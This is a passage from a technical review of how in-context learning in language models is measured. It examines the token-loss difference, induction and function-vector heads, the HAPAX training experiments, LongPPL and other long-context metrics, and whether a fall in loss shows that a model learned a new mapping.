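When the examples excluded the answer, the two models' accuracy started to rise at about the same point in training. Function-vector heads also formed in the HAPAX model, and disabling them harmed its abstractive performance. Yin and Steinhardt conjectured that induction heads are an early version of function-vector heads. Function-vector heads evidently don't need a large set of strong induction heads to develop from, but the HAPAX model still had one strong induction head and several weak ones, so a few may be enough.

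### The token-loss difference on tokens that cannot be copied

The ordinary model's token-loss difference jumped early in training, as in Olsson and colleagues' models, but the HAPAX model's difference fell during training. Şahin and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other sets of random starting weights. The ordinary models' difference peaked at 0.45 nats at step 1,600 and then stayed at 0.42. The HAPAX models' difference stayed near zero until step 1,800 and then fell below zero, meaning that the models predicted token 500 worse than token 50. These models still learned abstractive tasks from examples, so a model can acquire that ability without a positive token-loss difference.

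The gap between the ordinary value and the HAPAX value shouldn't be read as the contribution of copying, because part of it probably comes from the HAPAX model's avoidance of repeats. In the invented example, a model that neither copied nor avoided repeats would have the same average loss at positions 50 and 500, a difference of zero. If it avoided repeats, and its loss on them were 5.0 instead of 3.0, its average loss would rise from 3.2 at position 50 to 3.8 at position 500, a difference of −0.6.

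A proposed correction uses the same subtraction, but only on texts where copying could have predicted neither token 50 nor token 500. This leaves out the effect of repeats, so the result is roughly N(50) − N(500), the improvement on new tokens. For the invented model it would be zero.

On this measure, the ordinary model improves gradually during training, with no sudden jump. The HAPAX model scores slightly higher and has lower loss on new tokens at both positions, but the two models' scores are not significantly different. This is good evidence that the phase change in the original measure is mostly the model learning to copy. It also shows that the size of the difference depends heavily on which tokens are included.

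The corrected measure probably understates what an ordinary model gains from context, partly because the model has to divide its probability between repeats and new tokens. If it gives a total probability of q to the possible repeats, only 1 − q is left for new tokens, which adds −ln(1 − q) to its loss on them. Suppose q equals the share of repeats in the invented example, 0.1 at position 50 and 0.4 at position 500. The added loss is then 0.11 nats at the first position and 0.51 at the second, which lowers the corrected difference by 0.4. A real model can often predict when a repeat is coming, so the true effect should be smaller. The effect is small for the HAPAX model, because its training loss covered only tokens that were not repeats.

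The other reason is that the selection is stricter at position 500, where a new token must not complete any pair found in the preceding 499 tokens. Common phrases such as "of the" will usually have occurred by then, so the measure leaves them out more often than at position 50. The new tokens that remain are probably harder to predict in isolation. The original rule also classes some tokens as copyable that a model could predict without looking back, since "the" is a likely word after "of" in any text.

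### What the experiment leaves open

A stricter version of HAPAX did much worse on few-shot tasks. The original rule requires exact matches, so it treats "National" at the start of a line and "National" after a space as different tokens, although a model represents them in similar ways. The strict version therefore also left out tokens that only resembled earlier ones, as measured by the cosine similarity of the vectors that represent them (how closely the vectors point in the same direction). The researchers set a low threshold of 0.3 to catch as many near-copies as possible, and the rule removed 52.5% of the tokens from the loss.

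This model's accuracy on repeated random strings was 89% below the ordinary model's. On standard prompts, it averaged 10.9% accuracy on abstractive tasks, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model, and it did better on only 7 of the 24 tasks where the two models differed significantly. The gap was smaller when the examples excluded the answer, with 12.8% for this model and 15.1% for the ordinary one. This model was better at translation but never gave a correct answer on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge.

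Şahin and colleagues suggest that the stricter rule also removed useful training signal unrelated to copying. This is plausible because such a low threshold also catches many tokens that are not near-copies. Alternatively, abstractive learning may need some copying, and the original HAPAX model may have kept enough of it. The control that omitted tokens at random matched only the 31.7% rule, so it can't separate these explanations. A control that omitted 52.5% of tokens at random would help.

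The HAPAX result is also uncertain because the models trained for only 19,900 steps, about a seventh of a full Pythia run. That was more training than the estimated optimum for a model of this size, about 20 billion tokens, but it stopped soon after the point when function-vector heads first appeared in Yin and Steinhardt's Pythia models. If copying circuits contribute to the later gains in few-shot accuracy, the experiment would have ended too soon to show it.

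The main comparison also uses only one training run per method. Repeat runs with other starting weights showed the same pattern, though they used different hardware and number formats. A pair of models with 2.8 billion weights showed it too. In that pair, the HAPAX model had higher average accuracy even on standard prompts, 25.2% against 23.0%. Both accuracies are low, and tasks that need larger models or more complex reasoning could depend on copying in a different way.

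### Copying tokens and copying meanings

HAPAX discourages only verbatim copying, so a model can still lower its HAPAX loss by repeating an earlier idea in other words or another language. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that models have separate attention heads for this. These concept induction heads copy the meaning of a whole word, while token induction heads copy the next token.

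Feucht and colleagues used words that span several tokens, such as "waxwing", which one model splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". The prompt contains a string of random tokens, then the word, then the same random string again. At the end of the second string, a head that copies single tokens should make "w" more likely. They checked whether the head's output at that point also made "ax" more likely one step later. If it did, the head had probably carried information about the whole word.

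To isolate a head's effect, they took its output from this run and inserted it into another run whose first half consisted of different random tokens. The head's concept-copying score is the resulting increase in the probability of "ax". The token-copying score uses random tokens in place of the word and measures the increase in the probability of the next token.

In four models with about 7 or 8 billion weights, the heads that scored highest on the two tests hardly overlapped. The two kinds of head also attended to different tokens. When the next word was a repeat of "windowpane", token induction heads attended to the first token of its earlier occurrence, and concept induction heads attended mainly to the last. Earlier research had found that models tend to store a word's meaning at its last token.

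Feucht and colleagues then disabled heads of each kind while the models continued vocabulary lists. A typical prompt had ten foreign words followed by their English translations in the same order. In Llama 2 7B, disabling concept induction heads lowered accuracy on translations, synonyms and antonyms but not on verbatim copying. With token induction heads disabled, the model could no longer copy nonsense strings, but its translation was unaffected. It could still copy English words when either kind was disabled, since it could use the remaining heads. Two of the other models behaved similarly, but in Pythia 6.9B the effect of disabling token induction heads was less clear.

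With 32 token induction heads disabled, Llama 2 7B paraphrased sentences it was supposed to copy, for example changing the word order and replacing "to" with "on". Llama 3 8B rewrote a Python loop as a more compact equivalent. These are single examples, but they show that a model can reproduce a passage's meaning after losing much of its ability to copy the wording.

Concept induction heads also formed in the HAPAX model, with scores similar to the ordinary model's. Some of the improvement that remains in the corrected token-loss difference could therefore come from copying meanings. The texts this measure keeps have no verbatim repeat at the two positions, but they may contain a translation, another form of the same word, or a synonym of something earlier. A stricter version, which also excludes tokens similar to earlier ones, removes only part of any such copying.

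### Earlier experiments with damaged context

Before anyone had tied the fall in loss to induction heads, researchers altered the earlier text to find out what models use from it. In *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, O'Connor and Andreas (2021) trained models with GPT-2's architecture on about 100 million words of English Wikipedia. In each text, they altered 512 tokens of earlier context and measured the loss only on the tokens that followed (up to 512), which they left unaltered.

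They trained a separate model for each kind of alteration, because a model trained on normal text may do badly on scrambled text simply because it is unfamiliar. They could then compare how much useful information each alteration removed:

share removed = (loss with altered context − loss with intact context) / (loss without the context − loss with intact context)

A share of 0% means the alteration did no harm, and 100% means it did as much harm as deleting the 512 tokens. The table gives the shares for the first 256 tokens after the altered text and for the next 256.

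| Alteration to the earlier text | First 256 tokens | Next 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all the words | 41 | 84 |
| Divide the text into groups of three words and shuffle the groups | 31 | 50 |
| Shuffle the words within each group of three | 14 | 41 |
| Shuffle the sentences | 17 | 14 |
| Keep only names and quantities | 39 | 31 |
| Replace the text with the 512 tokens before it in the same article | 55 | 69 |

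Shuffling words within groups of three breaks up most pairs of neighbouring words, which an induction head needs in order to copy a sequence. It removed only 14% of the useful information for the first 256 tokens, and deleting every word except nouns removed only 20%. For the later tokens, keeping just nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs gave better predictions than keeping the whole text. Olsson and colleagues found this kind of result hard to reconcile with induction heads.

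Deleting words can't add information, so O'Connor and Andreas suspect that the deletion reduced overfitting, where a model learns quirks of its training texts that don't carry over to new ones. When they filled the freed space with nouns and verbs from further back, usable information rose by 0.2% for the first 256 tokens and fell by 0.6% for the next 256. This is consistent with their explanation but doesn't establish it.

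Copying could account for much of the token-loss difference despite these results. The alterations affected only distant text, so models could still copy from the intact tokens nearby. Extending the context from 256 to 768 tokens also lowered perplexity by only about 4%, or 0.04 nats of loss, and the shares in the table are shares of that small drop. Deleting everything except the nouns leaves many names intact, such as "Pierre Vinken", which a model trained on such text could learn to copy.

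When O'Connor and Andreas altered the text only after training, as *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* had done with LSTMs, deleting words made predictions much worse, even where models retrained on the altered text had lost almost no information. Testing a model this way can therefore exaggerate how much it depends on the exact form of the earlier text.

The replacement test checked whether distant context mainly helps a model identify an article's subject. Replacing the proper context with earlier text from the same article removed more than half of the useful information, even though such text usually has the same subject and style. For tokens that far back, the models relied less on exact word order than on which content words the passage contained and which words were near one another.

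## Whether the number can compare one model with another

After the phase change, the token-loss difference hardly varied between Olsson and colleagues' models. It stayed at about 0.4 nats for the rest of training, both in a model with two layers and in one with 13 billion weights. Yet the large models predicted text much better, with lower loss at every position, and they did best on late tokens. If the difference measures how well a model learns from context, then a tiny model does this as well as a large one, which is hard to believe.

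### Why models of every size scored about 0.4 nats

Olsson and colleagues also found only slight differences between their large models when they measured the fall in loss to position 8,192 from a range of earlier positions, so the choice of positions 50 and 500 does not explain the result. For some starting positions, the loss fell slightly more in the smaller models. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025), which follows the score through the training of the Pythia models, also describes it as seemingly robust to the choice of tokens.

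Large models have most of their advantage over small models by the tenth token of a text, and from then on the loss falls by roughly the same amount in all of them. Olsson and colleagues suggest that large models may have learned more about the world and so need less information from the text. For example, a model that has learned about *Harry Potter* could predict "Dursley" after a few words of the opening, while a model that hasn't could do so only after the name had appeared. Around token 100, the loss fell slightly more per token in the small models than in the large ones. Olsson and colleagues interpret this as the small models making easy gains that the large models had already made.

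"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" concludes that the same fall in loss is probably "more difficult in-context learning" for a large model, because a large model starts from a lower loss. On this reading, models with equal scores can differ in their ability to learn in context. The paper still calls it strange, though no longer shocking, that the score stays about the same across model sizes.

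Two models' losses can fall equally on one scale and by clearly different amounts on another. Suppose a small model's loss falls from 3.0 to 2.6 nats and a large model's from 2.0 to 1.6. Both fall by 0.4 nats, so the typical probability of the right token becomes 1.5 times as high in each. As a proportion of the starting loss, however, the small model's fall is 13% and the large model's is 20%. If the loss followed a pure power law of position, the exponents would be 0.062 and 0.097. Kaplan and colleagues did find larger exponents in larger models.

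The derivation by Riechers and colleagues suggests another explanation, which doesn't involve difficulty. A model's loss at each position is the lowest achievable loss plus some excess. If a model's excess is about the same at positions 50 and 500, it cancels when one loss is subtracted from the other, and the difference depends only on the text. The 0.4 nats would then be how much 450 more tokens of such text lower the loss of any reasonably good predictor, and the large models would have a smaller excess throughout.

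Later results better fit the idea that loss is harder to reduce when it starts lower. If the drop across the context depended only on the text, it would stay the same as a model improved, but in Kapl and colleagues' 3-billion-weight models it shrank as early predictions improved. A lower starting loss seems to leave less for the context to add. Nobody knows how to convert starting loss into difficulty, though, so the score can't be corrected for it.

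### How a worse model can get a higher score

Suppose some damage to a model raises its loss by 0.3 nats at position 50 and by 0.1 nats at position 500. Its score rises by 0.2 nats, although it now predicts worse at both positions. For two models A and B tested on the same texts,

score(B) − score(A) = [L_B(50) − L_A(50)] − [L_B(500) − L_A(500)]

The first bracket is how far B is behind A early in the text, and the second is how far behind it is late. Being behind early counts in B's favour. The table shows some invented models.

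| Model | Loss at position 50 | Loss at position 500 | Token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Damaged, worse at both positions | 3.3 | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| Worse early, unchanged late | 3.2 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Unchanged early, better late | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Better at both positions, mostly early | 2.5 | 2.3 | 0.2 |

Three of these models score 0.6, but only one of them predicts anything better than the original. The model with the lowest score predicts best at both positions.

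In Olsson and colleagues' ablations, disabling most heads other than induction heads raised the score. Suppose a disabled head had helped the model recall that Paris is the capital of France. Without it, the model fails to predict "Paris" at position 50. By position 500 the text may have already mentioned Paris, so the model can still copy the name. The ablation then increases the loss more at position 50 than at position 500, so the difference between the two losses grows.

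Comparing a fixed token's loss with a short and a long context avoids the problem that texts change as they go on. But the model that has forgotten the capital of France still gains more from the longer context on the token for that capital, because it has more to gain. Any measure of improvement depends on both how well a model uses the context and how much it needs it.

### Grown and looped models

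In October 2026, Kapl and colleagues compared models whose early and late losses differ in this way. They studied two ways of reusing computation across layers. A depth-grown model starts training with few layers and periodically duplicates a block of them, and the copies then train independently. A looped model passes its input through the same block of layers several times, and the weights stay shared throughout training.

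The main comparison is between three models that each apply 36 layers to the input:

- The baseline has 36 separate layers from the start and about 3 billion weights.
- The grown model started with four layers. At each growth step the researchers copied its middle four layers, together with the optimiser's record of recent updates. The model had all 36 layers for only about the last 30% of its training steps, which saved an estimated 26% of the computation.
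- The looped model has ten layers, then a block of eight that runs twice, then ten more. It has 28 distinct layers and about 2.45 billion weights.

All three trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. Kapl and colleagues then measured their loss on long web documents, up to position 4,096.

The grown and looped models both predicted early tokens worse than the baseline, with the largest gap in the first eight positions. Their loss then fell more than the baseline's, so both had a larger token-loss difference. The grown model caught up around position 1,000 and had lower loss after that, but the looped model still had higher loss than the baseline at the end of the text.

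At position 500, then, the grown model was still slightly behind. Both models beat the baseline on the conventional score, even though they predicted worse than it at both positions used to compute that score. The crossing point is approximate because the researchers plotted each doubling bin at its upper end. The grown model also had a lower average loss over the whole text than the baseline, but half of the 4,096 positions lie beyond 2,048, so that average mostly reflects the late positions.

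The table shows the loss results alongside accuracy on general benchmarks, with five examples in each prompt. MMLU tests knowledge of 57 subjects.

| | Baseline | Grown | Looped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on early tokens | – | Higher than baseline | Higher than baseline |
| Loss beyond position 1,000 | – | Lower than baseline | Higher than baseline |
| Token-loss difference | – | Larger than baseline | Larger than baseline |
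| Nine multiple-choice tasks (%) | 61.3 | 62.9 | 60.5 |
| MMLU (%) | 39.2 | 39.3 | 38.3 |

The models rank in the same order by accuracy on these benchmarks as by late loss, with the looped model last. The looped model ranks above the baseline, however, when they are compared by token-loss difference. The gaps in accuracy are small, and Kapl and colleagues trained each model only once, so the order could change with another run.

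The results on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, are more favourable to the looped model. The models wrote out solutions after seeing 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 worked examples and were scored only on the final answer. Both the grown and the looped model beat the baseline at every number of examples. The grown model's lead over the baseline widened with more examples, to about 7% at eight. The baseline almost caught up with the looped model at eight.

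The grown model's larger fall in loss comes with a growing benefit from examples, but the looped model's does not. The looped model was also ahead with no examples, and that part of its lead can't come from learning from examples. In a separate test on 19 few-shot tasks, the grown model finished above the baseline and the looped model finished close to it.

Kapl and colleagues conclude that both models benefit more from context. They have further evidence from ablations, in which disabling induction heads hurt later predictions more in these models. The loss curve supports the conclusion well for the grown model, which starts behind the baseline and ends up ahead of it on the same tokens. For the looped model, the curve is ambiguous. This model has almost a fifth fewer weights in which to store knowledge, and a model with less stored knowledge would also start further behind and recover part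 of the gap from the text. Its lead on GSM8K shows that it is good at something the loss doesn't capture, but that need not be learning from context.

Growing a model by duplicating its layers can also lower the score. After one duplication step, before any further training, a 1.7-billion-weight model had a token-loss difference of about −0.72 nats. Copying the layers had damaged predictions of late tokens more than predictions of early ones. A change in the score therefore shows where in the text predictions were damaged, not how badly.

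### Positions, documents and tokenizers

Averaging the loss over windows of positions, as Kapl and colleagues do, reduces noise but does not fix the starting-loss problem. Worse predictions at positions 40 to 60 raise the score just as worse predictions at position 50 do.

Restricting the measurement to long documents prevents a different distortion. Without this restriction, the late average would come from fewer and different texts than the early one. Suppose half of a collection consists of short forum posts with a loss of 3.4 nats at position 50, and the rest of articles with a loss of 2.8 at position 50 and 2.6 at position 500. If the posts end before position 500, the averages are 3.1 and 2.6, a difference of 0.5 nats. For the articles alone, the difference is 0.2. A model that improved only on forum posts would show a smaller difference across the collection, although its use of long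 contexts had not changed. With the restriction, however, the results apply only to long documents, and a model's early loss on these may differ from its early loss on text in general.

Models that divide text into tokens differently are harder to compare. Kapl and colleagues' 3-billion-weight models have a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, and their smaller models have one of 49,152. A larger vocabulary usually means longer tokens, so position 500 is further into the text and each token carries more information. If one model's tokens average four characters and another's average five, a difference of 0.4 nats per token is 0.10 nats per character for the first and 0.08 for the second. Scheibner and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring both context and loss in characters. Kapl and colleagues selected separate documents for each context length and compared models only with others of the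 same size.

The 500-token horizon is a larger limitation. It suited texts of 512 tokens, but the grown model's advantage appeared only beyond it, and many current models process more than 100,000 tokens. *Jet-Long* (2026), which extends a trained model's context, measures loss on the next 1,024 tokens of a book after 4,000, 8,000 and so on up to 128,000 tokens of context, over 100 books. Models can therefore be compared at each length, but the paper also averages the results over the lengths. The average gives 4,000 tokens as much weight as 128,000 and could hide a crossing like the one Kapl and colleagues found.

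### Why average loss is a poor guide to long-context ability

Measuring further into the text does not solve everything, because average loss is less informative there. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) reports that perplexity on short texts predicts performance on short tasks well, but that the relation is much weaker for long contexts. In an early example, *Giraffe* (2023) measured perplexity on the last 256 tokens of contexts of various lengths. Perplexity rose sharply when a context was too long for a model to handle. Within the range a model could handle, perplexity was less sensitive than a retrieval test to failures to use the context, and the two measures ranked the models differently.

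*What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to averaging over all tokens. It uses LongEval, a test where a model must retrieve a value from a long list. In an answer such as "the register content in line tender-clause is 45129", only the number depends on the distant text. The other words follow from the question, so a model with a short context can predict them.

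They computed perplexity separately for answer tokens and all other tokens in two models, with prompts of 2,000 to 28,000 tokens. As the prompt length changed, perplexity on the answer tokens tracked accuracy closely, while perplexity on the other tokens was almost unrelated to accuracy. Most tokens are not answer tokens, so the average mainly reflects perplexity on the other tokens.

Ordinary text has no marked answers, so Fang and colleagues look for tokens that depend on distant context. For each token x they compute

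long–short difference = ln P(x | full context) − ln P(x | last K tokens)

where K is small, for example 64. This is the gain from a longer context on a fixed token. With a strong model doing the calculation, most answer tokens in LongEval had a value above 2, meaning that the full context made them at least 7.4 times as likely, while most other tokens were below 0.5. Sorting tokens by this value alone identified the answer tokens with 85.6% accuracy. Some of the errors were tokens that the model still predicted badly with the full context, and excluding those raised the accuracy to 98.2%.

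In a collection of long government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens had a value above 2. Fang and colleagues' measure, LongPPL, is perplexity on such key tokens only. Across the models they tested, ordinary perplexity on these reports showed almost no correlation with scores on LongBench, a set of long-context tasks, while LongPPL had a correlation of −0.96. (The sign is negative because lower perplexity is better.)

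The token-loss difference has the same weakness because it averages over all tokens at each position. Suppose 5% of tokens depend on distant text, and a new model lowers the loss on them by 1 nat. Its average late loss falls by only 0.05 nats. A model that is 0.05 nats worse at position 50 and otherwise unchanged gets the same increase in its score.

LongPPL has been useful for comparing models of different sizes. In *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 31 to 821 million weights, first on short texts and then on 32,000-token ones. They measured LongPPL for 109 combinations of size and training. Its logarithm followed a formula with three terms, one each for the number of weights, the amount of short-text training and the amount of long-text training. Each term shrank as a power law as its quantity grew. When fitted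 to the smaller models, the formula predicted the results for larger ones with an average error below 2%. Olsson and colleagues' score, by contrast, was about the same for every size they trained.

LongPPL can rank models because it is a late loss with no early loss subtracted. For the same reason, it doesn't separate the use of context from general ability, so a model that knows more will also do better on key tokens. Qiao and colleagues therefore also report ShortPPL, the perplexity on well-predicted tokens whose prediction got slightly worse with distant context. If a new model improves on both measures, part of the gain probably comes from general ability.

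The choice of key tokens introduces problems of its own:

- The selection depends on a reference model. Qiao and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B to choose one set of tokens for all their models, so the comparison is fair in that every model faces the same tokens. But a use of context that the reference model lacks never enters the set.
- "Distant" depends on the cutoff. Fang and colleagues give 64 tokens as an example, while Qiao and colleagues count only what lies outside a chunk of 4,000 tokens.
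- Few tokens remain. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) leaves out texts with fewer than ten key tokens because their results sometimes spiked to extreme values. With ten tokens, a single loss of 10 nats adds 1 nat to the average and multiplies the perplexity by 2.7.

Selecting tokens also helps only where distant context matters. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compares ways of writing out step-by-step reasoning in fairly short texts. There, two versions of LongPPL had rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.62, compared with 0.82 for ordinary perplexity.

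### When loss and accuracy disagree

Fang and colleagues considered whether the problem came from the averaging or from the loss itself, and attributed it to the averaging. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, accept that averaging is a problem but argue that the loss is one too.

They first prove, for strings of 0s and 1s, that if a transformer of a common kind copies some arbitrarily long string confidently, there must be other strings that it copies wrongly with almost the same perplexity. They tested this on a string of 0s and on the same string with a 1 at the end, using a small model of their own and Gemma 3 4B. As the strings grew, the average losses on the two converged, while the chance of copying the final 1 collapsed. This can happen because one large loss barely changes the average over a long string. For example, if 999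 tokens each had a loss of 0.01 nats and the last had a loss of 7, the average over 1,000 tokens would be only 0.017.

Measuring fewer tokens would avoid that effect, as Veličković and colleagues acknowledge. Their other result applies even to a single token. Take a task with two possible answers, and a model that always gives its preferred answer the same probability c and is right a share a of the time. Its average loss is

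−a · ln c − (1 − a) · ln(1 − c)

A model that is right 80% of the time with a confidence of 0.8 has a loss of 0.50 nats. One that is right 85% of the time with a confidence of 0.99 has a loss of 0.70, because each of its rare errors adds a large loss. The less accurate model therefore has the lower loss. This isn't necessarily a defect, since overconfidence is a real fault in a predictor, but a lower late loss, even on the right tokens, doesn't guarantee more correct answers. When Veličković and colleagues followed a model through training on a simple task, such reversals occurred mainly when the test data differed from the training data.

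### Reports that support a comparison

A report avoids the starting-loss problem if it gives the late loss beside the difference, as Kapl and colleagues do. In the table above, loss falls by 0.6 in the damaged model and by 0.4 in the undamaged one, so a reader given only the differences might think the damaged model learns better from context. A reader who also sees that loss falls from 3.3 to 2.7 in the damaged model and from 3.0 to 2.6 in the undamaged one can tell that the damage made the model worse.

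The whole loss-by-position curve is better still, since two points would have missed the grown model's crossing. *Forgetting Transformer* notes that a flat curve can mean either that the distant text is useless or that the model can't use it. If another model's loss keeps falling on the same texts, the distant text was useful and the first model failed to use it.

The clearest way to compare two models is to subtract one's loss from the other's at each position on the same tokens. Differences in difficulty between early and late tokens then largely cancel out. Using the same text also reduces noise. If each model's loss has a standard deviation of 3 nats across 10,000 texts, the gap between their average losses has a standard error of 0.042 nats when they are tested on different texts, and 0.009 nats when they are tested on the same texts and their losses have a correlation of 0.95.

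*Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (2026) plots how much a model with an additional memory lowers perplexity relative to an ordinary one, every 128 tokens, in ten documents longer than the 4,000 tokens the ordinary model reads at once. One kind of memory gave a fairly constant advantage. The kind that can store information from earlier segments gave sudden gains at particular points, where the researchers think it used that information. An average over positions would show only that both kinds lowered perplexity.

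The standard error of 0.009 nats covers variation from the choice of texts, not variation between training runs. A second run with different starting weights could differ by more, and even neighbouring snapshots of one run can differ noticeably. Qiao and colleagues found that snapshots from training at a constant learning rate had higher and more erratic losses than models whose learning rate had been lowered at the end. Averaging the weights of the last four snapshots removed most of the gap. For their smaller models, they also repeated the long-text training three times and averaged the results.

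## Whether falling loss shows that a new mapping was learned

A model that predicts token 500 better than token 50 may have learned something new from the text, or it may have recognised something it knew from training. Even a well-measured loss curve doesn't show which happened. In a footnote, Olsson and colleagues say that "metalearning", another name for in-context learning, has the controversial implication that the model learns a new ability, when it may only be "locating" one it already has.

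### Recognition, binding and new rules

Suppose a text lists words, each followed by the label "plus" or "minus", and the two labels are equally common. A model with nothing to go on has a loss of ln 2, or 0.693 nats, on each label. The text could help it in three ways:

- **Task recognition.** The words are chemical elements, and "plus" marks the metals. The model knows from training which elements are metals. A few examples tell it what the labels mean, and it can then label "tungsten", which the text has not mentioned before.
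- **Binding.** The words are nonsense, and the writer tossed a coin to label each one. The model can label "dax" only if the text has already done so.
- **Task learning.** The labels follow a rule that no training text contained, such as one that combines a word's first letter with its length. The model works out the rule from the examples and applies it to a nonsense word that it has not seen.

In each case the loss on the label falls from 0.693 nats to nearly zero. The loss at position 500 averages thousands of such tokens, and we can't tell from this average why any of them became easier to predict.

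A researcher can separate the cases by controlling the text. Testing the model on a word that the text has not labelled rules out binding. Ruling out recognition is harder, because it requires a rule that was absent from training, and nobody can check a web-sized training set for every rule it might contain. Few-shot accuracy has the same problem. Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *In-Context Language Learning* that a few English–Spanish sentence pairs will make a language model translate, although the pairs don't come close to specifying how to translate Spanish. Most of that mapping was already in the weights. Lampinen and colleagues describe an even clearer case, in which models do a task correctly although the answers in the examples are random. Finding a function-vector head that represents such a task doesn't show that the task was new.

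### How far recognition alone can lower the loss

The ideal predictor for two known coins more than halved its loss without learning anything about coins. But its loss stopped falling after a few flips, and the token-loss difference starts at position 50. One can calculate how many known sources it would take to produce a fall of 0.4 nats that late.

Assume that the text is stationary, and that a predictor told the source would have the same average loss c at every position. A predictor that has to infer the source has an excess loss e(j) = L(j) − c. Added up over positions, the excess cannot be larger than the initial uncertainty about the source, which is ln N for N equally likely sources:

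e(1) + e(2) + … + e(50) ≤ ln N

The excess never rises with position, so each of the 50 terms is at least e(50), and e(50) is at least L(50) − L(500), or 0.4. Therefore

ln N ≥ 50 × 0.4 = 20

and N is at least e^20, about 485 million.

Just 29 independent yes-or-no properties are enough to distinguish 2^29, or about 537 million, sources. A document's spelling conventions, subject, formality and layout could easily supply 29 such properties. The number of sources required is a minimum, which applies only if the reader learns about the source at a steady rate up to position 50 and has nothing left to learn by position 500. A more gradual curve would require more sources. But a predictor that already encoded exactly how each property affects the text could show the whole fall that Olsson and colleagues measured, so the fall does not prove that a model learned a new mapping.

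A network would not store the half a billion sources in the calculation one at a time, so recognition can't always mean looking something up in a list. The network would have to learn the properties separately, along with how they combine, and could then recognise a combination that never occurred in training. It is harder to say whether a source with such a combination was already known.

### Learning that the average hardly registers

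A model can also learn a good deal from the text with almost no effect on the token-loss difference. Take the nonsense words with random labels, and suppose that labels make up 1% of tokens at every position. At position 50, they all follow words that the text has not labelled yet. At position 500, they all follow words that it has. A model that remembers every label has a loss of 0.693 nats on the early labels and none on the late ones, which adds

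0.01 × 0.693 ≈ 0.007

nats to the token-loss difference. That is less than 2% of a difference of 0.4. Yet the model has acquired information that no amount of training could have given it, because every text assigns the labels afresh.

Sampling noise would hide an effect of this size. With the spread of losses assumed earlier, a difference computed from 10,000 texts has a standard error of about 0.04 nats, six times the effect. The effect would reach two standard errors only with about 1.5 million texts. Comparing the model with one that only guesses the labels, on the same texts, helps, but perhaps not enough. The two average losses at position 500 differ by 0.007 nats, which is less than the standard error of 0.009 in the earlier example of a comparison on shared texts.

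The effect is larger if the labels are harder to guess. With 1,000 equally likely labels, remembering one saves 6.9 nats, and the contribution rises to 0.07 nats. But the size of the contribution depends on how common and how surprising the labels are, not on how the model predicts them. In the two-label case, it would be 0.007 nats whether the model remembered each label or worked out a new rule behind them. Conversely, the HAPAX models learned abstractive tasks without a positive token-loss difference.

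The obvious remedy is to measure only how well the model predicts the labels. Kapl and colleagues did this with small transformers trained on images from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. Each sequence had eight labeled images, four from each of two classes, followed by an image to classify. The labels 0 and 1 swapped at random between sequences, so a mapping stored in the weights couldn't help, and guessing gave 50% accuracy. All four designs they tested reached almost 100% by a million training steps.

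In another version, each class kept its label throughout training, and the class of the final image always appeared among the examples. The model could then answer from the sequence or from its weights. Kapl and colleagues tested learning from context on new classes with reassigned labels, and stored associations on training classes that the examples left out. Accuracy on the context test rose early and then gradually declined, while accuracy on the stored associations improved. A model can therefore switch from one way of answering to the other while still answering the training queries correctly, so the switch may not be visible in its loss on those queries.

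### Whether copying is already a new mapping

The strongest reply to these arguments is based on induction heads. Olsson and colleagues stress that such a head does not store a fixed table of which token follows which. Their random-token test allows 2^400 different strings, so the model has almost certainly never seen the one it is given. The first time through the string, nothing suggests that token B will follow token A. When the string repeats, the model expects B after A even though its weights have not changed, so it has learned a new link from the text.

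Olsson and colleagues call this a simple form of few-shot learning. They add that induction heads can in some sense work outside the training distribution, if the patterns early in the text still hold later. Lampinen and colleagues make a similar claim about their memory task. On this view, if falling loss comes largely from copying, it shows that models learn new mappings, if only small ones.

The objection is that the mapping covers only the cases listed in the text. If A hasn't appeared before, a head that copies exact matches can't predict what follows it. Similarly, somebody who has memorised twenty Spanish words can't yet translate a twenty-first. Most people who ask whether a model learned a mapping want to know whether it can handle new cases. An induction head does apply a general rule, that whatever followed before will follow again, but the model learned that rule in training.

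The last part of the objection would rule out all learning, since every learner starts with some procedure that it did not get from the data. The procedure for linear regression is fixed before there is any data, and we still say that it learns a slope. The better argument is that a fitted line, unlike a list of the data points, gives predictions for unseen inputs.

Whether remembering the examples counts as learning the mapping depends on the mapping. Lampinen and colleagues distinguish functions defined item by item, such as "dog" gets 1 and "cat" gets 2, from functions defined by a single relation, such as matching a country to its capital. Random labels can only be learned by remembering them, but a model can remember examples of a rule without learning the rule. It seems fair to count copying as binding new items, and to require correct answers on unseen inputs before saying that a model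 has learned a rule.

Olsson and colleagues compare induction heads to a nearest-neighbour method, which answers a new question by finding the most similar old one. They use this comparison to explain why loss should fall across a text, since such methods improve with more examples. If a head matches tokens that are merely similar to A, it can handle inputs that the text has not shown. But the similarity comes from training, and the method works only where that similarity is a good guide to the new mapping.

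### Formal languages held out of training

Akyürek and colleagues built RegBench to test whether models can pick up a new language from examples. The languages are artificial. Each comes from a probabilistic automaton, a machine that moves between states and emits a symbol with every move. The construction works as follows:

1. Choose between 4 and 12 states, and between 4 and 18 symbols.
2. Give each state between one and four outgoing moves, each with its own symbol and its own destination. The machine picks among a state's moves with equal probability.
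3. Generate 10 to 20 strings of up to 50 symbols from one machine and join them into a single sequence, about 382 symbols long on average.

The test sequences come from machines that never appeared in training, so a model has to infer each language's rules for which symbols can follow which from the strings in its context.

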